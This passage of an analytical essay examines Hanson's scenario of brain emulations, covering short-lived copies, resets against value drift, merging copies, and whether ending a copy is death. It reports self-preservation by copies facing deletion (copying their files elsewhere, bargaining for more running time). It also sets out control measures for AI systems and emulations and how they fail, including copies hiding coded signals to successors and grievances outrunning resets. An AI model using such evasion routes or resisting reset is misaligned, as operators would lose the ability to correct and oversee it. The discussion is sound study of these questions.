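Spurs suit jobs in which a worker needs to know little beforehand and has little to pass on afterwards, such as checking permits against a fixed list of rules. Hanson also describes a job that only short-lived copies could do. Suppose an inventor wants to convince a buyer that her design works without revealing it. Each puts a spur into a sealed "safe", where the inventor's spur explains the design to the buyer's. The safe then releases a single bit, such as yes or no, and both spurs end. The buyer can trust the answer because it is practically his own opinion, and the design stays secret.

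Most skilled jobs are larger than this, so somebody has to divide them up. Ought, a research organisation, wanted to know whether people can solve hard problems by splitting them into small, self-contained parts. Ought's *Progress update* (2018) describes Relay, a project Ought set up to see what strategies people would come up with if the software did not force one on them.

In *Solving math problems by relay*, Goldhaber and Evans report that each player worked on a mathematical programming puzzle for up to ten minutes, then passed her notes and code to another player who had not seen any of the earlier work. A chain of players ended when one of them computed the correct answer. Each puzzle would have taken one of these players 20 to 90 minutes alone.

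Between September and November 2018, 103 programmers started 40 puzzles and solved four. They worked for 48 hours in total, over 288 turns, which is only about 72 minutes per puzzle. Only 25 of the puzzles had chains of more than five people. Many chains therefore stopped before even a lone programmer would have finished. Goldhaber and Evans made no rigorous comparison with people working alone, and they conclude only that relay is probably less efficient for inexperienced players.

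Individual chains are more informative than the totals. On one puzzle, 41 players in a row made substantial progress but never got the right answer, probably because of a mistake in a single line of code. To find it, a player had to understand both the puzzle and the program, and ten minutes was too short for that, so each player built on the mistake and passed it on. On another puzzle, the final answer was off by only about one part in a hundred million.

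One player wrote in a comment that he sometimes opened a ten-page document with no clear next step, and in a few cases he spent his entire ten minutes reading. He made the most progress when an earlier player had left him a job he could do without understanding the whole puzzle, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. Players also began to mark up their notes to show which parts others could skip, and some used their turns just to tidy the document and list the next steps. In terms of the formula, they were using working time to reduce the next player's *b*.

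Good notes can also mislead. Goldhaber and Evans mention a study in which people took turns improving a tool and could pass on only limited information. Those who received a theory of how the tool worked could do worse, and the researchers suspected that the theory made them stop experimenting too early. A spur who inherits a confidently stated but mistaken explanation might also stop too early, especially since the explanation would come from someone who thinks exactly as she does.

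Hospitals have a similar problem with handovers. Doctors who work shorter shifts are less tired, but their patients pass more often to a doctor who does not know them. *Are Residents' Extended Shifts Associated With Adverse Events?*, a commentary on the survey by Barger and colleagues, notes that some earlier studies of shorter working hours found fewer complications or errors, some found no change and some found more. Extra handovers may be part of the explanation, since poor briefing would offset some of the benefit of having more alert doctors.

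Spurs would have several advantages over the relay players. They could work for an hour or a day instead of ten minutes. A ten-minute briefing would take up a relay player's whole turn but only a sixth of an hour-long one. Spurs would all be copies of one person, so each would find the others' notes and code easy to follow. The player who commented said that the relay felt much like returning to his own work after a break, when missing notes also caused him trouble. Copies could also start from a snapshot of somebody who had already studied the problem. Hanson expects employers to usually copy whole teams together, in which case the members would already know each other.

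None of these advantages would help much with knowledge that nobody saved or wrote down. A detective who spends a year on a conspiracy may solve it because of an odd remark she heard in the second month and did not think worth recording. Her employer could take a snapshot every evening and start each day's work from the latest one, but she would then effectively be a permanent worker, with a year of experience that might have changed her loyalties. If he uses spurs instead, and each needs three hours of reading before she can do one useful hour of work, he has to run them for 4 hours per hour worked rather than 2. He may still end up like the 41 programmers, with an early mistake that nobody has time to find.

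## Saving and resetting a mind to prevent drift

A year on one case may change an emulated detective's loyalties as well as her knowledge. Value drift is a change in what a mind wants that results from its experience and that nobody relying on the mind intended. If her employer has saved checkpoints of her mind along the way, he can reset her to one from before the change. This restores her old loyalties, but she loses everything she has learned since that checkpoint.

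### Resetting one worker or a whole staff

When an operator resets one worker, the people around her still remember the period she has lost. A permit clerk reset to her state at breakfast can ask the clerk at the next desk what happened during the morning.

In Shulman's police force of identical copies, the operator regularly resets the whole staff. He could stagger the replacements so that some officers always know what is going on and can brief the others, but those officers can also pass on grievances. If he replaces everyone at once, no officer remembers anything since the checkpoint, and the force must rely on its files and what outsiders say. A burglar who has fooled the officers with a story can then use it again the next day.

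An operator needs only one checkpoint for a staff made from one template, but if the officers come from different people, he needs a checkpoint of each. He also has to save them all at about the same moment, or after a reset one officer will remember a conversation that her partner has lost.

### How often an operator could save a mind

Hanson estimates that at least one archive copy would be made every five subjective minutes. At 1,000 times human speed, that is at least one every 0.3 seconds of real time, or 288,000 a day.

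Storing a mind costs very little compared with running it, so the figure is less extravagant than it sounds. *Time flies when robots rule the earth* (Grace, 2015) explains the reasoning behind Hanson's estimate of how slowly emulations might run. An emulation needs about the same amount of memory at any speed, so slowing it down saves money only until memory becomes the main cost. Hanson put that point between a hundred-trillionth and a millionth of human speed.

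Even if keeping a copy of an emulation in memory costs a millionth as much as running her at human speed, running her at 1,000 times human speed costs about a billion times as much as keeping one copy. If an operator saved her every five minutes of her subjective time and never deleted anything, it would take over nine calendar years for storage to cost as much as running her. Hanson guesses that the whole era would last only a year or two. This calculation leaves out the cost of writing each copy and sending it somewhere safe, which may be why his interval is five minutes rather than a few seconds.

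Frequent checkpoints also help an operator find out what went wrong. Suppose an emulation passed her loyalty tests a year ago and fails them now, and he has saved a checkpoint every five waking minutes in between, about 70,000 in all. He tests a copy from the middle of the year, then one from the middle of whichever half contains the change, and so on. Seventeen rounds narrow the change down to five minutes, if she changed once and did not change back. He can then look up what she was reading at the time. If she became disloyal gradually, there is no single moment to find. Hanson expects courts to use archived copies similarly, to clarify what somebody knew and intended.

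### Why working changes what a mind wants

In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman list four things that change people's values: their physical condition (starvation, for example), their age, social pressure, and new information or arguments. An operator could control an emulation's physical condition, since he runs her simulated body, and a few hours of ageing hardly matter. But in almost any job she will talk to colleagues and learn new facts, so social pressure and new information could still change her values.

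Learning is a risk because people seem to store their values in the same form as their skills. Finnveden and his co-authors describe human values as "a distributed combination of many heuristics, intuitions, and patterns of thought". After a thousand audits, a tax inspector spots false receipts more quickly, but she may also have come to despise or pity traders. In Hanson's scenario, engineers understand brains too poorly to remove her new feelings while keeping her new skill.

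If a mind's goals sat in a separate file, it could learn anything without changing them. In *Shulman On Superorgs* (2011), Hanson suspects that Shulman's general argument relies on this picture, in which every part of a large mind can use few resources to share a small, fixed file of values. He doubts that values separate so easily from everything else. Parts of a large system that adapt to different local conditions may come to want different things, and he thinks finding and removing the differences could take a lot of resources. The objection has less force against resets, because an operator who restores a whole mind doesn't need to know where its values are.

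Hanson goes further in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), a review of *What We Owe the Future* by the philosopher William MacAskill. MacAskill argues that immortal AI systems or uploaded people could preserve one set of values indefinitely. Hanson replies that firms, cities and nations are roughly immortal and their values still change, that people's values change within a lifetime, and that software "consistently rots". These examples are good evidence that a working mind will drift, but weak evidence that a saved one will, because they all involve things that people keep using and adapting. A program copied to a disk in 1995 and never edited is still the same program, even if no modern computer will run it.

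Some experiments with AI suggest that reading and talking can be enough to shift a mind's opinions. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) reports a 54.7 per cent shift in the stated beliefs of OpenAI's GPT-5 after ten rounds of discussion about moral dilemmas and questions about safety. xAI's Grok 4 showed a 27.2 per cent shift on political issues after reading texts from the opposing side. In tasks where each choice of tool implied a belief, the models' choices shifted in line with their stated beliefs. A language model's stored parameters normally stay fixed during a conversation while the text it works from grows, so clearing the text resets the model. Language models are not brains, though, and a change of opinion on a political issue is very different from a change of allegiance.

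### Why error correction is not enough

Computer engineers know how to protect stored data from damage. The simplest method is to keep several copies and use the value that most of them hold for each bit. If each bit has a one-in-a-million chance of damage and there are three copies, the chance that a given bit is damaged in at least two of them is about three in a trillion. Adding copies reduces this chance exponentially, and more efficient codes do the same with less storage. Engineers can protect a calculation by running each step on several machines and using the most common result. Finnveden and colleagues note that the hardware required grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. These methods assume that errors occur independently, so an operator also has to keep copies far enough apart that one earthquake cannot destroy them all.

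None of this helps when a mind changes while everything is working correctly. If three computers run the same guard in step, and she reads a pamphlet that persuades her that the ruler is a fraud, all three will produce exactly the same persuaded guard.

### Matching the method to the job

Finnveden and colleagues therefore propose a procedure for an institution whose members might drift. They wrote it mainly for AI systems, but much of it would also suit emulations.

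For work that needs little background, the institution often resets its workers to a well-tested state. Each copy then has less time to drift, and testers need to try only the experiences that fit into one short run. Frequent resets also prevent anyone from winning a worker's trust over several weeks, because a clerk who is reset every eight hours doesn't remember earlier conversations.

An engineer who designs weapons may have to think about one problem for years, so frequent resets would ruin her work. Instead, copies who have spent much less time on the problem would supervise and retest her, and she would need their approval for every new design. They would sometimes misjudge her work, but their main job would be to stop anything catastrophic. Before she starts, experimenters could also look for the smallest change to a trusted mind that gives it the skill she needs, and test the result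 thoroughly.

A supervisor must learn enough to recognise a dangerous design, and what she learns may change her as it changed the engineer. Finnveden and colleagues would use many testers, so that a few unaffected ones can raise the alarm and have the operator reset the engineer and the other testers together. They also suggest that a supervisor could monitor the engineer's thinking for signs of changed goals without learning the reasons for the change. That would take far better technology for reading minds than is available in Hanson's scenario.

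Supervisors also need a standard for judging a worker. They could each rely on their own understanding of the institution's goal, or a central body could interpret it for everyone. With a central body, supervisors only check that workers roughly know what it would want and intend to do it. Finnveden and colleagues lean towards this arrangement for complex goals, because the institution can put a lot of resources into getting one interpretation right, and workers who are unsure can ask. Since an error by the central body would affect everyone, they suggest having several interpreters who settle their disagreements before anyone acts on the answer.

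For a high-stakes decision, the institution starts fresh copies of the original mind. The copies have had no time to drift, and they need to learn only what the decision requires, but the briefing could sway them. Finnveden and colleagues would give each copy a different summary, with the evidence and arguments in a different order, and then have the copies compare their views. Some copies could advise on how to brief the rest.

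Suppose officers must decide whether to fire on a crowd based on five reports. Five reports can be read in 120 orders, so 120 copies can each read them in a different order. If most of the copies that read about a dead policeman first want to fire, and most of those that read about him last do not, the order is influencing the decision. Finnveden and colleagues treat this as a reason to suspect drift if the copies think the order should not matter.

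They would also suspect drift if a well-informed copy wanted something that plainly contradicted the original goal. In less obvious cases, a less-informed copy can judge a short but faithful summary of what the well-informed copy now wants, and object if it breaks a rule she never wanted anyone to break. This seems a useful safeguard, but it will also flag some people who have only learned something. Many doctors and judges hold views that would have shocked them as students, and some of those views are right.

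A majority vote helps against drift that occurs at random. If each of 11 copies independently has a 10 per cent chance of having drifted, the chance that at least six have drifted is about 0.03 per cent. The voters need slightly different backgrounds, since identical copies with identical briefings would all vote the same way. They also need to vote before too many of them have drifted, because once 63 per cent have drifted in the same direction, a large panel will almost always support the drifted view.

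### How much drift resets could remove

Nobody has measured how quickly an emulation would drift, so the following example uses an invented rate. Suppose that in each hour of running, a loyal copy has a constant 1 in 10,000 chance of drifting, and that no copy drifts back. After *t* hours without a reset, the share of copies that have drifted is

1 − e^(−*t*/10,000).

After 10,000 hours this comes to 63 per cent. That is nearly 14 months of continuous running for the emulation, but at 1,000 times human speed it takes only ten hours of real time.

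Now suppose the operator resets each copy every eight hours. By the end of a run, a copy has a 0.08 per cent chance of having drifted. The average chance over the run is half that, 0.04 per cent, so in a staff of a million with staggered resets, about 400 copies will have drifted at any time. If he resets them all together, the number climbs from zero to about 800 during each run and returns to zero at the reset.

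| Hours between resets | Average share drifted | Drifted copies in a staff of a million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005% | 50 |
| 8 | 0.04% | 400 |
| 168 (one week) | 0.84% | 8,400 |
| 1,000 | 4.8% | 48,000 |
| 10,000 | 37% | 370,000 |

(The last figure is below 63 per cent because it is an average over the whole run, including the early hours when few copies have drifted.)

The group of 400 disloyal copies changes throughout the day. A million copies running around the clock complete 24 million hours in a subjective day, so about 2,400 of them drift each day even with resets every eight hours. The resets only limit how long each one stays disloyal, which is four hours on average. A disloyal permit clerk can do little harm in that time, but an officer with access to heavy weapons might need only ten minutes, so a ruler with many such officers would still need other safeguards.

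The assumption of a constant drift rate matters a great deal. Perhaps people seldom change sides without brooding for weeks, so the hourly risk starts at zero and rises in proportion to the time since the last reset. If 63 per cent of copies would still drift within 10,000 hours without resets, resetting them every eight hours would almost eliminate drift, leaving only about one copy in five million drifted at any time. Resets would do much less to prevent sudden changes of loyalty, which a single discovery might cause in the first hour of a run.

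### What a reset cannot cure

Resetting a copy to the template also restores any fault the template has. If the original woman was already planning to betray the ruler when she was scanned, every fresh copy will wake up with the same plan. Error correction will preserve that plan along with her other memories, and only loyalty tests could reveal it.

The danger returns whenever the operator updates the template. At the invented rate, an emulation who trains for another 1,000 hours has a 9.5 per cent chance of drifting. If she drifts and he makes his next million copies from her, they will all share the change. If a million separate workers each went 1,000 hours without a reset, about 95,000 would drift, and the other 905,000 could oppose them. Copying from an updated template replaces the near-certainty that some staff are disloyal with a small chance that all of them are. The operator can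 reduce that chance by testing her again and keeping the old template, but he cannot rely on a vote among her copies.

Resets also fail when the same information makes every fresh copy disloyal. For example, an archive might contain proof that the ruler forged his claim to the throne, and each copy of the archivist might find it an hour into her run and change sides. If the operator resets her every eight hours, she is disloyal for seven of them. Briefing the copies in different orders doesn't help if they all reach the same conclusion, and neither does a majority vote, since every copy would vote against the ruler.

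He could remove the document, but somebody has to recognise it first, and a human-level censor may react to it just as the archivists did. Finnveden and colleagues suggest using weak AI systems to recognise troublesome material and keep it away from the others. That might work for one known document, but it would be much harder for a fact that people can piece together from old newspapers and tax records. In the extreme case, they say, an institution could halt philosophical inquiry, or even all technological and social change, so that its members never face a question the original values do not settle.

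It is also unclear whether the archivists have drifted at all. If they were always loyal to the lawful ruler, they may be applying their original values correctly to a new fact. Finnveden and colleagues say that whether a change counts as drift or as a proper response to new information depends on the institution's goal. They think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate the internal sources of drift it wanted to, but they do not claim to have identified every source. They accept that institutions that pursue philosophy far enough might all end up behaving in much the same way. In that case, only institutions that refused some inquiries could keep whatever values they started with.

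Finally, a reset does not erase what a copy has left outside her mind. A guard who expects a reset can write a note to her successor, who thinks as she does and will probably believe her. She can prove that she wrote it by mentioning a childhood memory she has never shared. The operator can't simply ban notes, because many jobs depend on handovers.

Shulman faces this problem when he imagines joint teams of inspectors from rival countries who are regularly reset to saved states. He would allow them only short, public messages, to stop them from using codes. But copies of one person could get around this limit unusually easily, because they share every memory up to the checkpoint. Each can guess which innocent phrase the other would choose as a signal, even if they have never discussed it. One phrase might be enough to direct a successor to a particular file.

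A grievance can also survive resets by passing between colleagues. Suppose each guard is reset every eight hours, at staggered times, and a guard with a grievance wins over one colleague every two hours. A new recruit has an average of four hours before her own reset, enough to recruit two more, so the grievance spreads faster than the resets remove it. With resets every two hours, each recruit would win over only half a colleague on average, and the grievance would die out. Resetting all the guards at once would end it immediately, unless someone had written it down.

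## Lost learning, ageing templates and the difficulty of merging copies

Resets and short lives keep a worker loyal by throwing away her experience, most of which is useful. Hanson counts this against spurs, which save money but give up the chance to learn from their tasks. Even the best notes a spur leaves her successors can't give them her practice. After 500 operations, a surgeon may sense that a stitch won't hold before she can say why. A copy made from a template saved before those operations lacks that sense.

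The size of the loss depends on how much the template still had to learn. On the earlier estimate, a one-hour spur with a 15-minute briefing does about 1.6 times as much work per hour of running as a permanent worker. The permanent worker is therefore the better choice only if experience that the template lacks makes her over 60 per cent more productive. That is unlikely in a job that has not changed for years, because the operator can save the template after the worker has mastered the job. It could easily happen in a new job, where the template is little better than a beginner.

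### Why brief copies may innovate less

In *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson argues that there could be much less innovation if a single central emulation allowed only short-lived copies of herself, perhaps in vast numbers. Copies who spend long enough in different jobs adapt to them, so one becomes a better auditor and another a better interrogator. To give later copies both improvements, the operator needs one mind that contains both, and there may be no easy way to make one. Otherwise, the operator has to pick one copy as the next template, and the copy who does best on average may be much worse at each job than its best specialist.

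Suppose an untrained copy produces 100 units a day in each of three jobs. Four months in one job raise her output there to 125, and a year raises it to 150. A copy who spends the whole year in one job then averages 117 across the three, while a copy who divides the year equally averages 125. An operator who can keep only one of them will keep the generalist, who produces 25 fewer units a day in each job than a specialist in that job would. With 50 jobs, the generalist would spend about a week on each and learn very little.

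Innovation would probably suffer too, since people often think of improvements only after doing a job long enough to be annoyed by it. Hanson expects innovation to matter less to emulations than to us, because more of their economy's growth would come from adding inputs, but still to matter greatly.

The objection is strongest against a regime that requires the same saved state to be used for every job. An operator can avoid much of the loss by keeping a separate template for each job. In a note added to *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson expects something like this, with all the workers in some range of tasks copied from one intensely trained emulation. He grants that these copies would agree on values more easily, but he sees no particular reason to expect much more coordination on larger scales.

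A ruler with 1,000 specialist templates would have to test 1,000 minds. If each has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of being disloyal in a way the tests missed, the chance that at least one is disloyal is about 63 per cent. But a single disloyal template would corrupt only one trade.

### Saving a copy after she has learned

Shulman's method partly solves the problem of lost learning. The operator takes a new snapshot after a copy has studied for a job, and can then make as many copies as he wants that keep what she learned. But studying may also have changed her loyalties, so the operator has to test the new snapshot.

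Retesting her takes little time. If 3,000 copies simultaneously take a ten-hour test at 1,000 times human speed, they finish in 36 seconds of real time. Together they run for 30,000 subjective hours, which the operator recovers only if the new checkpoint saves his later copies more than that in total. If it saves each copy three minutes, he needs over 600,000 copies. A tax office might use that many, but a detective's knowledge of one conspiracy may be useful to only 100 copies, and it would have to save each of them more than 300 hours.

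He could run a shorter test, but from 300 clean results he could conclude, with 95 per cent confidence, only that she defects in at most about 1 per cent of such situations, ten times the limit he had established for the old template. An operator trying to limit his costs will therefore test his clerks more thoroughly than his detectives and weapons designers, even though the latter could do him far more harm.

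A new checkpoint also preserves only one copy's learning. If 100 copies each spend a year on a different problem, the operator can build on only one of them and loses the other 99 years of experience, except for what is in their notes. One emulation could instead work through all 100 problems in turn, but that would take a subjective century, about as long as Hanson expects a mind to stay useful.

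### Why averaging two copies fails

Merging, if it worked, would combine what the separate copies had learned into one mind. In 2010, a contributor to the Extropy mailing list, a forum on future technology, proposed that an uploaded person could split into copies to do several tasks and rejoin afterwards. He suggested that merging the copies' data on the strength of each synapse would merge their long-term memories.

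Merging two copies is attractive because they start with the same connections, so an operator can compare each connection in one with its counterpart in the other. But averaging the connections weakens what either copy has learned. Suppose a brain cell fires only when its input reaches 1, and in the template the connection from the sight of a red lamp to this cell has strength 0. One copy learns that a red lamp means fire, and her connection rises to 1, while the other never sees a red lamp and stays at 0. The average is 0.5, which is too weak to make the cell fire, so the merged mind ignores the lamp.

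Adding each copy's changes to the template works better. The connection then has strength 0 + 1 + 0 = 1, and the lesson survives. This goes wrong when both copies have changed the same part of the brain. If both have learned about the lamp, the connection's strength rises to 2. If one copy has used a group of cells to remember a colleague's face and the other has used the same cells for a password, the merged woman may think of the password whenever she sees the colleague.

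Such clashes become more common as more copies merge. Suppose each copy's learning alters a random 1 per cent of her cells. When two copies merge, each cell altered in the first has a 1 per cent chance of also being altered in the second. When 50 merge, it has a 39 per cent chance of also being altered in at least one of the other 49.

These examples are much simpler than a brain, which also grows new connections and loses old ones, so after a while some connections in one copy would have no counterpart in the other. Orion's Arm, a science-fiction reference site, describes this problem for its fictional minds and concludes that averaging diverged copies does not create a viable person. Both this conclusion and the mailing-list proposal are conjecture, because nobody has a pair of emulations to test them on.

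Programmers can combine work they have done separately. In *Would an artificial intelligence “grow old”?* (2015), the computer scientist Daniel Lemire notes that over 14,000 programmers have contributed to the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. This is possible partly because the code is modular. If a phone has no sound, the fault is probably in a sound driver of a few thousand lines, and a programmer can repair it without touching the other 20 million. Lemire thinks brains are modular too, since a stroke can blind somebody without paralysing her. But modules that large would not help much with merging, because two copies of a detective who have followed different suspects will probably have changed in much the same parts of the brain.

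### Joining minds by connecting them

Sotala and Valpola (2012), in *Coalescing Minds*, propose connecting minds instead. Engineers would link two brains with connections like those inside each brain, until either mind could consciously recall whatever the other knew. The model is the corpus callosum, a bundle of 200 to 250 million nerve fibres that joins the two halves of a human brain. On their account, cutting it leaves two conscious minds, each with its own knowledge and preferences. They expect that connecting two brains would do the reverse and probably take at least millions of connections. By comparison, one implant they cite, which let a person control a robotic hand by thought, had 96 electrodes.

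With emulations, an engineer could add the connections in software, without surgery, but would still have to know which cells to connect. Sotala and Valpola also point out that if somebody later separated the brains, each mind would lose access to what the other knew. While joined, the two would probably have only one focus of attention, so two workers would have become one but would still need the hardware for two brains. A mind joined from 100 copies might cost 100 times as much to run as a single copy, which would make it an expensive template.

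Sotala and Valpola prefer a design that uses an exocortex, an artificial extension that works with the brain as smoothly as the brain's own parts work with each other. Several people could connect their exocortices and share one store of memories, while each kept their own focus of attention. But to build that store, engineers would have to combine the changes that each person's experience makes to connections, so they would again face the problem of clashing changes.

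Sotala and Valpola argue that this is possible in principle because most of the cortex uses variations of one general algorithm, scientists already understand fairly well how it produces attention, and it can already transfer information between areas. They cite an experiment on young animals in which surgeons rerouted fibres from the eyes to the area that normally handles sound, which then developed visual representations. The experiment is good evidence that a young brain can learn to use unfamiliar input, but much weaker evidence that two adult brains could make sense of each other's memories.

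Every step of merging is conjecture, and so is the claim that merging would be hard. Sotala and Valpola acknowledge that their argument glosses over many practical details and empirical questions. Twelve years later, Zohny and Savulescu's *When Two Become One* (2024) still used hypothetical examples to discuss the ethics of linking minds.

Hanson assumes in his main scenario that copies stay separate. He lists mind merging only as a variation, along with quantum computing and smaller cities. Rutt said on The Jim Rutt Show that the book has only about two paragraphs on emulations exchanging anything richer than language.

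If merging became easy, Hanson's objection about innovation would be much weaker. A ruler would still have to test the merged mind, since one disloyal copy might pass her disloyalty on to it. Sotala and Valpola expect merging to create trust, because each mind could assure the other that it was committed to their common goal, but this would not reassure a ruler who stayed outside the merger.

### Whether minds wear out with experience

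Without merging, a template has to learn one job after another to accumulate skills, and Hanson thinks this works only for a limited time. He writes in *Why Does Software Rot?* that systems that adapt to particular contexts tend to become more fragile and harder to adapt to new ones. He sees this in brains, software, product designs, species and single cells. An emulation whose mind has become too inflexible has to retire.

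His figures for when this happens vary. In the interview for MIT IDE, he said a useful career lasts perhaps a subjective century, and he said much the same to Rutt. In his book and a later post on his blog, Overcoming Bias, he says a few centuries. At 1,000 times human speed, one century lasts about 37 calendar days and three last about 110.

Lemire disputes the whole idea. He argues that constant modification has made Linux and the Apache web server far more flexible. If updates damaged software, the most heavily modified programs should age fastest, but he believes they tend to be the most robust. He adds that old people's brains suffer physical damage, such as lost neurons and inflammation, which an artificial mind is unlikely to have.

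Hanson replies by distinguishing content from architecture. Content is whatever people can easily add or change without changing the rest of the system, and architecture is everything else. An architecture becomes harder to change as people fit more content to it. He thinks Lemire's examples have lasted because their core architecture suits a stable problem, and that programmers who need a different architecture usually have to start again.

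On Hanson's distinction, a clerk who learns new tax rates every year is only adding content and might keep doing so for centuries. She would struggle if the state abolished taxes and she had to rethink how a government raises money. But we can't use the distinction to predict when an emulation would wear out. Every old mind so far has lived in an old brain, so nobody knows how much of the decline comes from experience rather than damage. If most of it comes from damage that the emulation software does not reproduce, a template might last much longer than a century.

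A template ages only when the operator runs her further and saves the result, so making copies does not age her. A million spurs who each work for one day gain over 2,700 years of experience between them, but none is more than a day older than the template.

### How quickly a stored template goes out of date

A template does not age if her operator never updates her, but the world changes while she is in storage. The figures below assume that the economy doubles every month, compared with every 15 years today, and that most people run at 1,000 times human speed.

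| Time in storage | Experience of everyone else | Growth of the economy | Time for the same growth today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 2.7 years | 2.3% | 6 months |
| 1 week | 19 years | 17% | 3.5 years |
| 37 days | 100 years | 2.3-fold | 18 years |
| 1 year | 1,000 years | 4,096-fold | 180 years |

A template a few weeks old should therefore still be useful in many jobs. An emulation who works from a subjective age of 20 to 80 finishes her career in 22 days, before the economy doubles. Even a career of 100 subjective years lasts only slightly longer than one doubling.

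By the time a ruler has kept a template for a calendar year, the economy has grown as much as it would in 180 years at today's rate. This comparison probably overstates the change in working methods, since Hanson expects more of the growth to come from added inputs. Everyone a new copy meets has also lived through a thousand years of history that she missed. If a ruler staffed his police from one unchanged saved state for several calendar years, the officers would understand very little of what they saw.

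Knowledge of people would probably go out of date faster than technical skill. An officer whose template is one week old meets residents who have had 19 years to change their slang, friends and politics. She can still check a permit but may not have heard of the political party the ruler fears most.

The operator could keep the template up to date without ageing her much. If she needs one subjective year of study per calendar month, she ages only 24 years over two calendar years. But any change that the loyalty tests miss in one update carries over into later versions. If each of 24 monthly updates has a 1 per cent chance of introducing such a change, the chance that at least one does is 21 per cent.

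If he saved the template at a subjective age of 25, he could also train her again from that checkpoint, and another 25 years of education and work would take only nine calendar days. He would already know her temperament, but her new life might change her loyalties, so he would have to check them again. He couldn't do this with the earliest templates, because they were made from people in mid-career.

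Hanson expects the emulation economy to scan at least dozens of human children to obtain flexible young minds. Peter McCluskey doubts that human regulators would allow it, since even a large population of emulations might not have much influence over human law. In *How Culturally Plastic?*, Hanson answers that separate local bans would fail, for much the same reason that Shulman gives about bans on copying. Even if a ruler obtained a scanned child, the child would have no adult loyalties to test until he had raised her.

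For any post, the ruler has to choose between a fresh copy, whom he has reason to trust but who knows little about recent events, and an experienced one, who knows the job but is no longer quite the person he tested. Suppose he hears of a plot. One detective has followed the suspects for a subjective year, about nine hours by the clock, and may have come to sympathise with them. A fresh copy of her template comes from a state that passed 3,000 loyalty tests, but she has never heard of the suspects. He can have the fresh copy check the detective's conclusions, but she will depend on the detective for most of her information about the plot.

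## Consent, bargaining power and the moral standing of short-lived copies

Replacing an experienced detective with a fresh copy means deleting the experienced one, and she may object. Since she has hardly any future left to lose, she could try to send her file to another machine, hide a warning for her successor, or trade what she knows for more running time. Shulman expects self-concerned emulations to prefer escape to deletion.

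Copies can share all their values and still have this problem. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman point out in *AGI and Lock-in* that human goals are partly agent-relative, meaning that they refer to the person who has them. If a million copies each want their own survival rather than the ruler's, they have a million different aims and may fight each other for hardware. Short lives therefore protect a ruler only if his copies do not much mind ending. They might not mind because they don't regard ending as death, or because they do and accept it.

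### Ending as a forgotten evening

Hanson expects emulations to see a copy who ends after a short task as a part of themselves that they choose not to remember. Shulman, borrowing a comparison from Hanson's 1994 article, suggests that if psychological similarity is what matters, deleting an emulation and replacing her with a copy from the night before may be no worse than forgetting a night of carousing.

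Shulman bases this on the philosopher Derek Parfit, who argued that what matters in survival is a psychological relation between the earlier and the later person. Parfit distinguishes two such relations. Psychological connectedness consists of direct connections, such as remembering yesterday's breakfast or carrying out a plan made this morning. Psychological continuity consists of overlapping chains of strong connectedness. A woman of 70 may remember nothing of being seven, and so have few direct connections with that girl. But she remembers being 60, at 60 she remembered being 50, and so on back to the girl, so she is psychologically continuous with her.

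Suppose an operator saves a template at nine o'clock and starts two spurs from her, A and B, who both work until ten. A is strongly connected to the template because she remembers the template's whole life and carries out her plans. If the operator saves A at ten and later starts a successor from that state, the successor will remember A's hour and be connected to A. But B remembers nothing that A did after nine and won't act on any plan that A made after nine. The two spurs are very similar, but they have no direct connections with each other after the split. A chain of connections can join them only by going back in time to the template and then forward again, and most people who hope to survive are not hoping for that kind of link.

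A spur who ends unsaved therefore has an ancestor and perhaps many siblings, but no successor. If only psychology counts, the drinker at eleven has no successor either, because the woman who wakes up remembers everything until eight in the evening but nothing of dancing at eleven. The two cases differ mainly because the drinker's brain carries on, and because drink rarely erases every effect of an evening (she may keep a new dislike, for example). Someone who thinks only psychological relations matter should treat a forgotten evening and an ended spur much alike, while a person who thinks the same brain must continue can be untroubled by the forgotten evening and still regard a spur's ending as death.

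The comparison with a forgotten evening becomes less convincing the longer the copy lives. For an emulation with 50 years of memories, one hour is about one part in 440,000 of her life. A detective who has followed her suspects for a year would lose 2 per cent of hers, perhaps including a marriage, and few people would consider that a similar loss.

### What philosophers think of a similar case

Shulman cites a survey of professional philosophers about an imaginary teletransporter, a machine that destroys a traveller's body and builds an exact copy elsewhere out of new matter. The survey, run by the philosophy index PhilPapers, asked whether the traveller survives. Carroll (2009), in *Who Are You?*, reported the first results, from 931 philosophers. PhilPapers repeated the question in 2020 and added one about replacing a brain with a digital emulation. These are the shares who accepted or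 leaned towards each answer:

| Question | Survival | Death | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teletransporter, 2009 | 36.1% | 31.1% | 32.6% |
| Teletransporter, 2020 | 35.2% | 40.1% | 24.8% |
| Mind uploading, 2020 | 27.5% | 54.2% | 18.4% |

Opinion probably moved less than the table suggests. The 2009 figures count people who skipped the question as "other", while the 2020 figures leave them out. Counting them in 2020 too gives 31.1 per cent for survival and 35.4 per cent for death. PhilPapers also invited a much broader group in 2020, and 23 per cent of them completed the survey. When it compared similar departments across the two years, the teletransporter question was not among the ten with the largest changes, the smallest of which was 3.1 points.

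The answers are weak evidence about spurs, because the traveller has a successor who remembers everything up to the moment the machine destroyed her. As Shulman acknowledges, the question covers an individual's descendants, not her copy-siblings. A philosopher could consistently believe that the traveller survives but the spur dies. The respondents were also judging an imaginary case and did not face destruction themselves.

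An employer needs only people who accept deletion, even if the average philosopher wouldn't. Scott Alexander argues in *Book Review* that at least some emulations will be relaxed about deletion and will volunteer for short tasks. Even if only one person in 1,000 felt this way, a million candidates would include about 1,000 of them, as many as there are successful clans in Hanson's scenario. They would also have to be outstanding workers, so the employer might have to consider more candidates.

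This selection makes the emulations' own opinions poor evidence about whether ending a copy is death. If employers copy only people who say it isn't, almost every emulation will say the same, whether or not they are right.

### Accepting death for a cause

A copy can also believe that ending is death and still accept it. Shulman suggests that a soldier who would die for her country might be willing to do so a hundred million times if other copies could take up her projects and commitments. A consequentialist, who judges actions by their results, might agree to be replaced by an emulation who would do more good.

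This willingness is more useful to a ruler than the belief that ending is forgetting in some situations, and less useful in others. A copy who thinks of ending as forgetting is calm only while she expects her line to continue. If the ruler decides to retire her template, she faces what she herself would call death, which the soldier might still accept. But a soldier who would die to stop an invasion may refuse to die to keep a tax register accurate, and most spurs do work of that kind. If the soldier stops believing in the cause, the ruler loses her loyalty and her consent to ending together. A copy who thinks of ending as forgetting may turn against the ruler and still not resist her next reset.

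### Agreeing to the terms before copying

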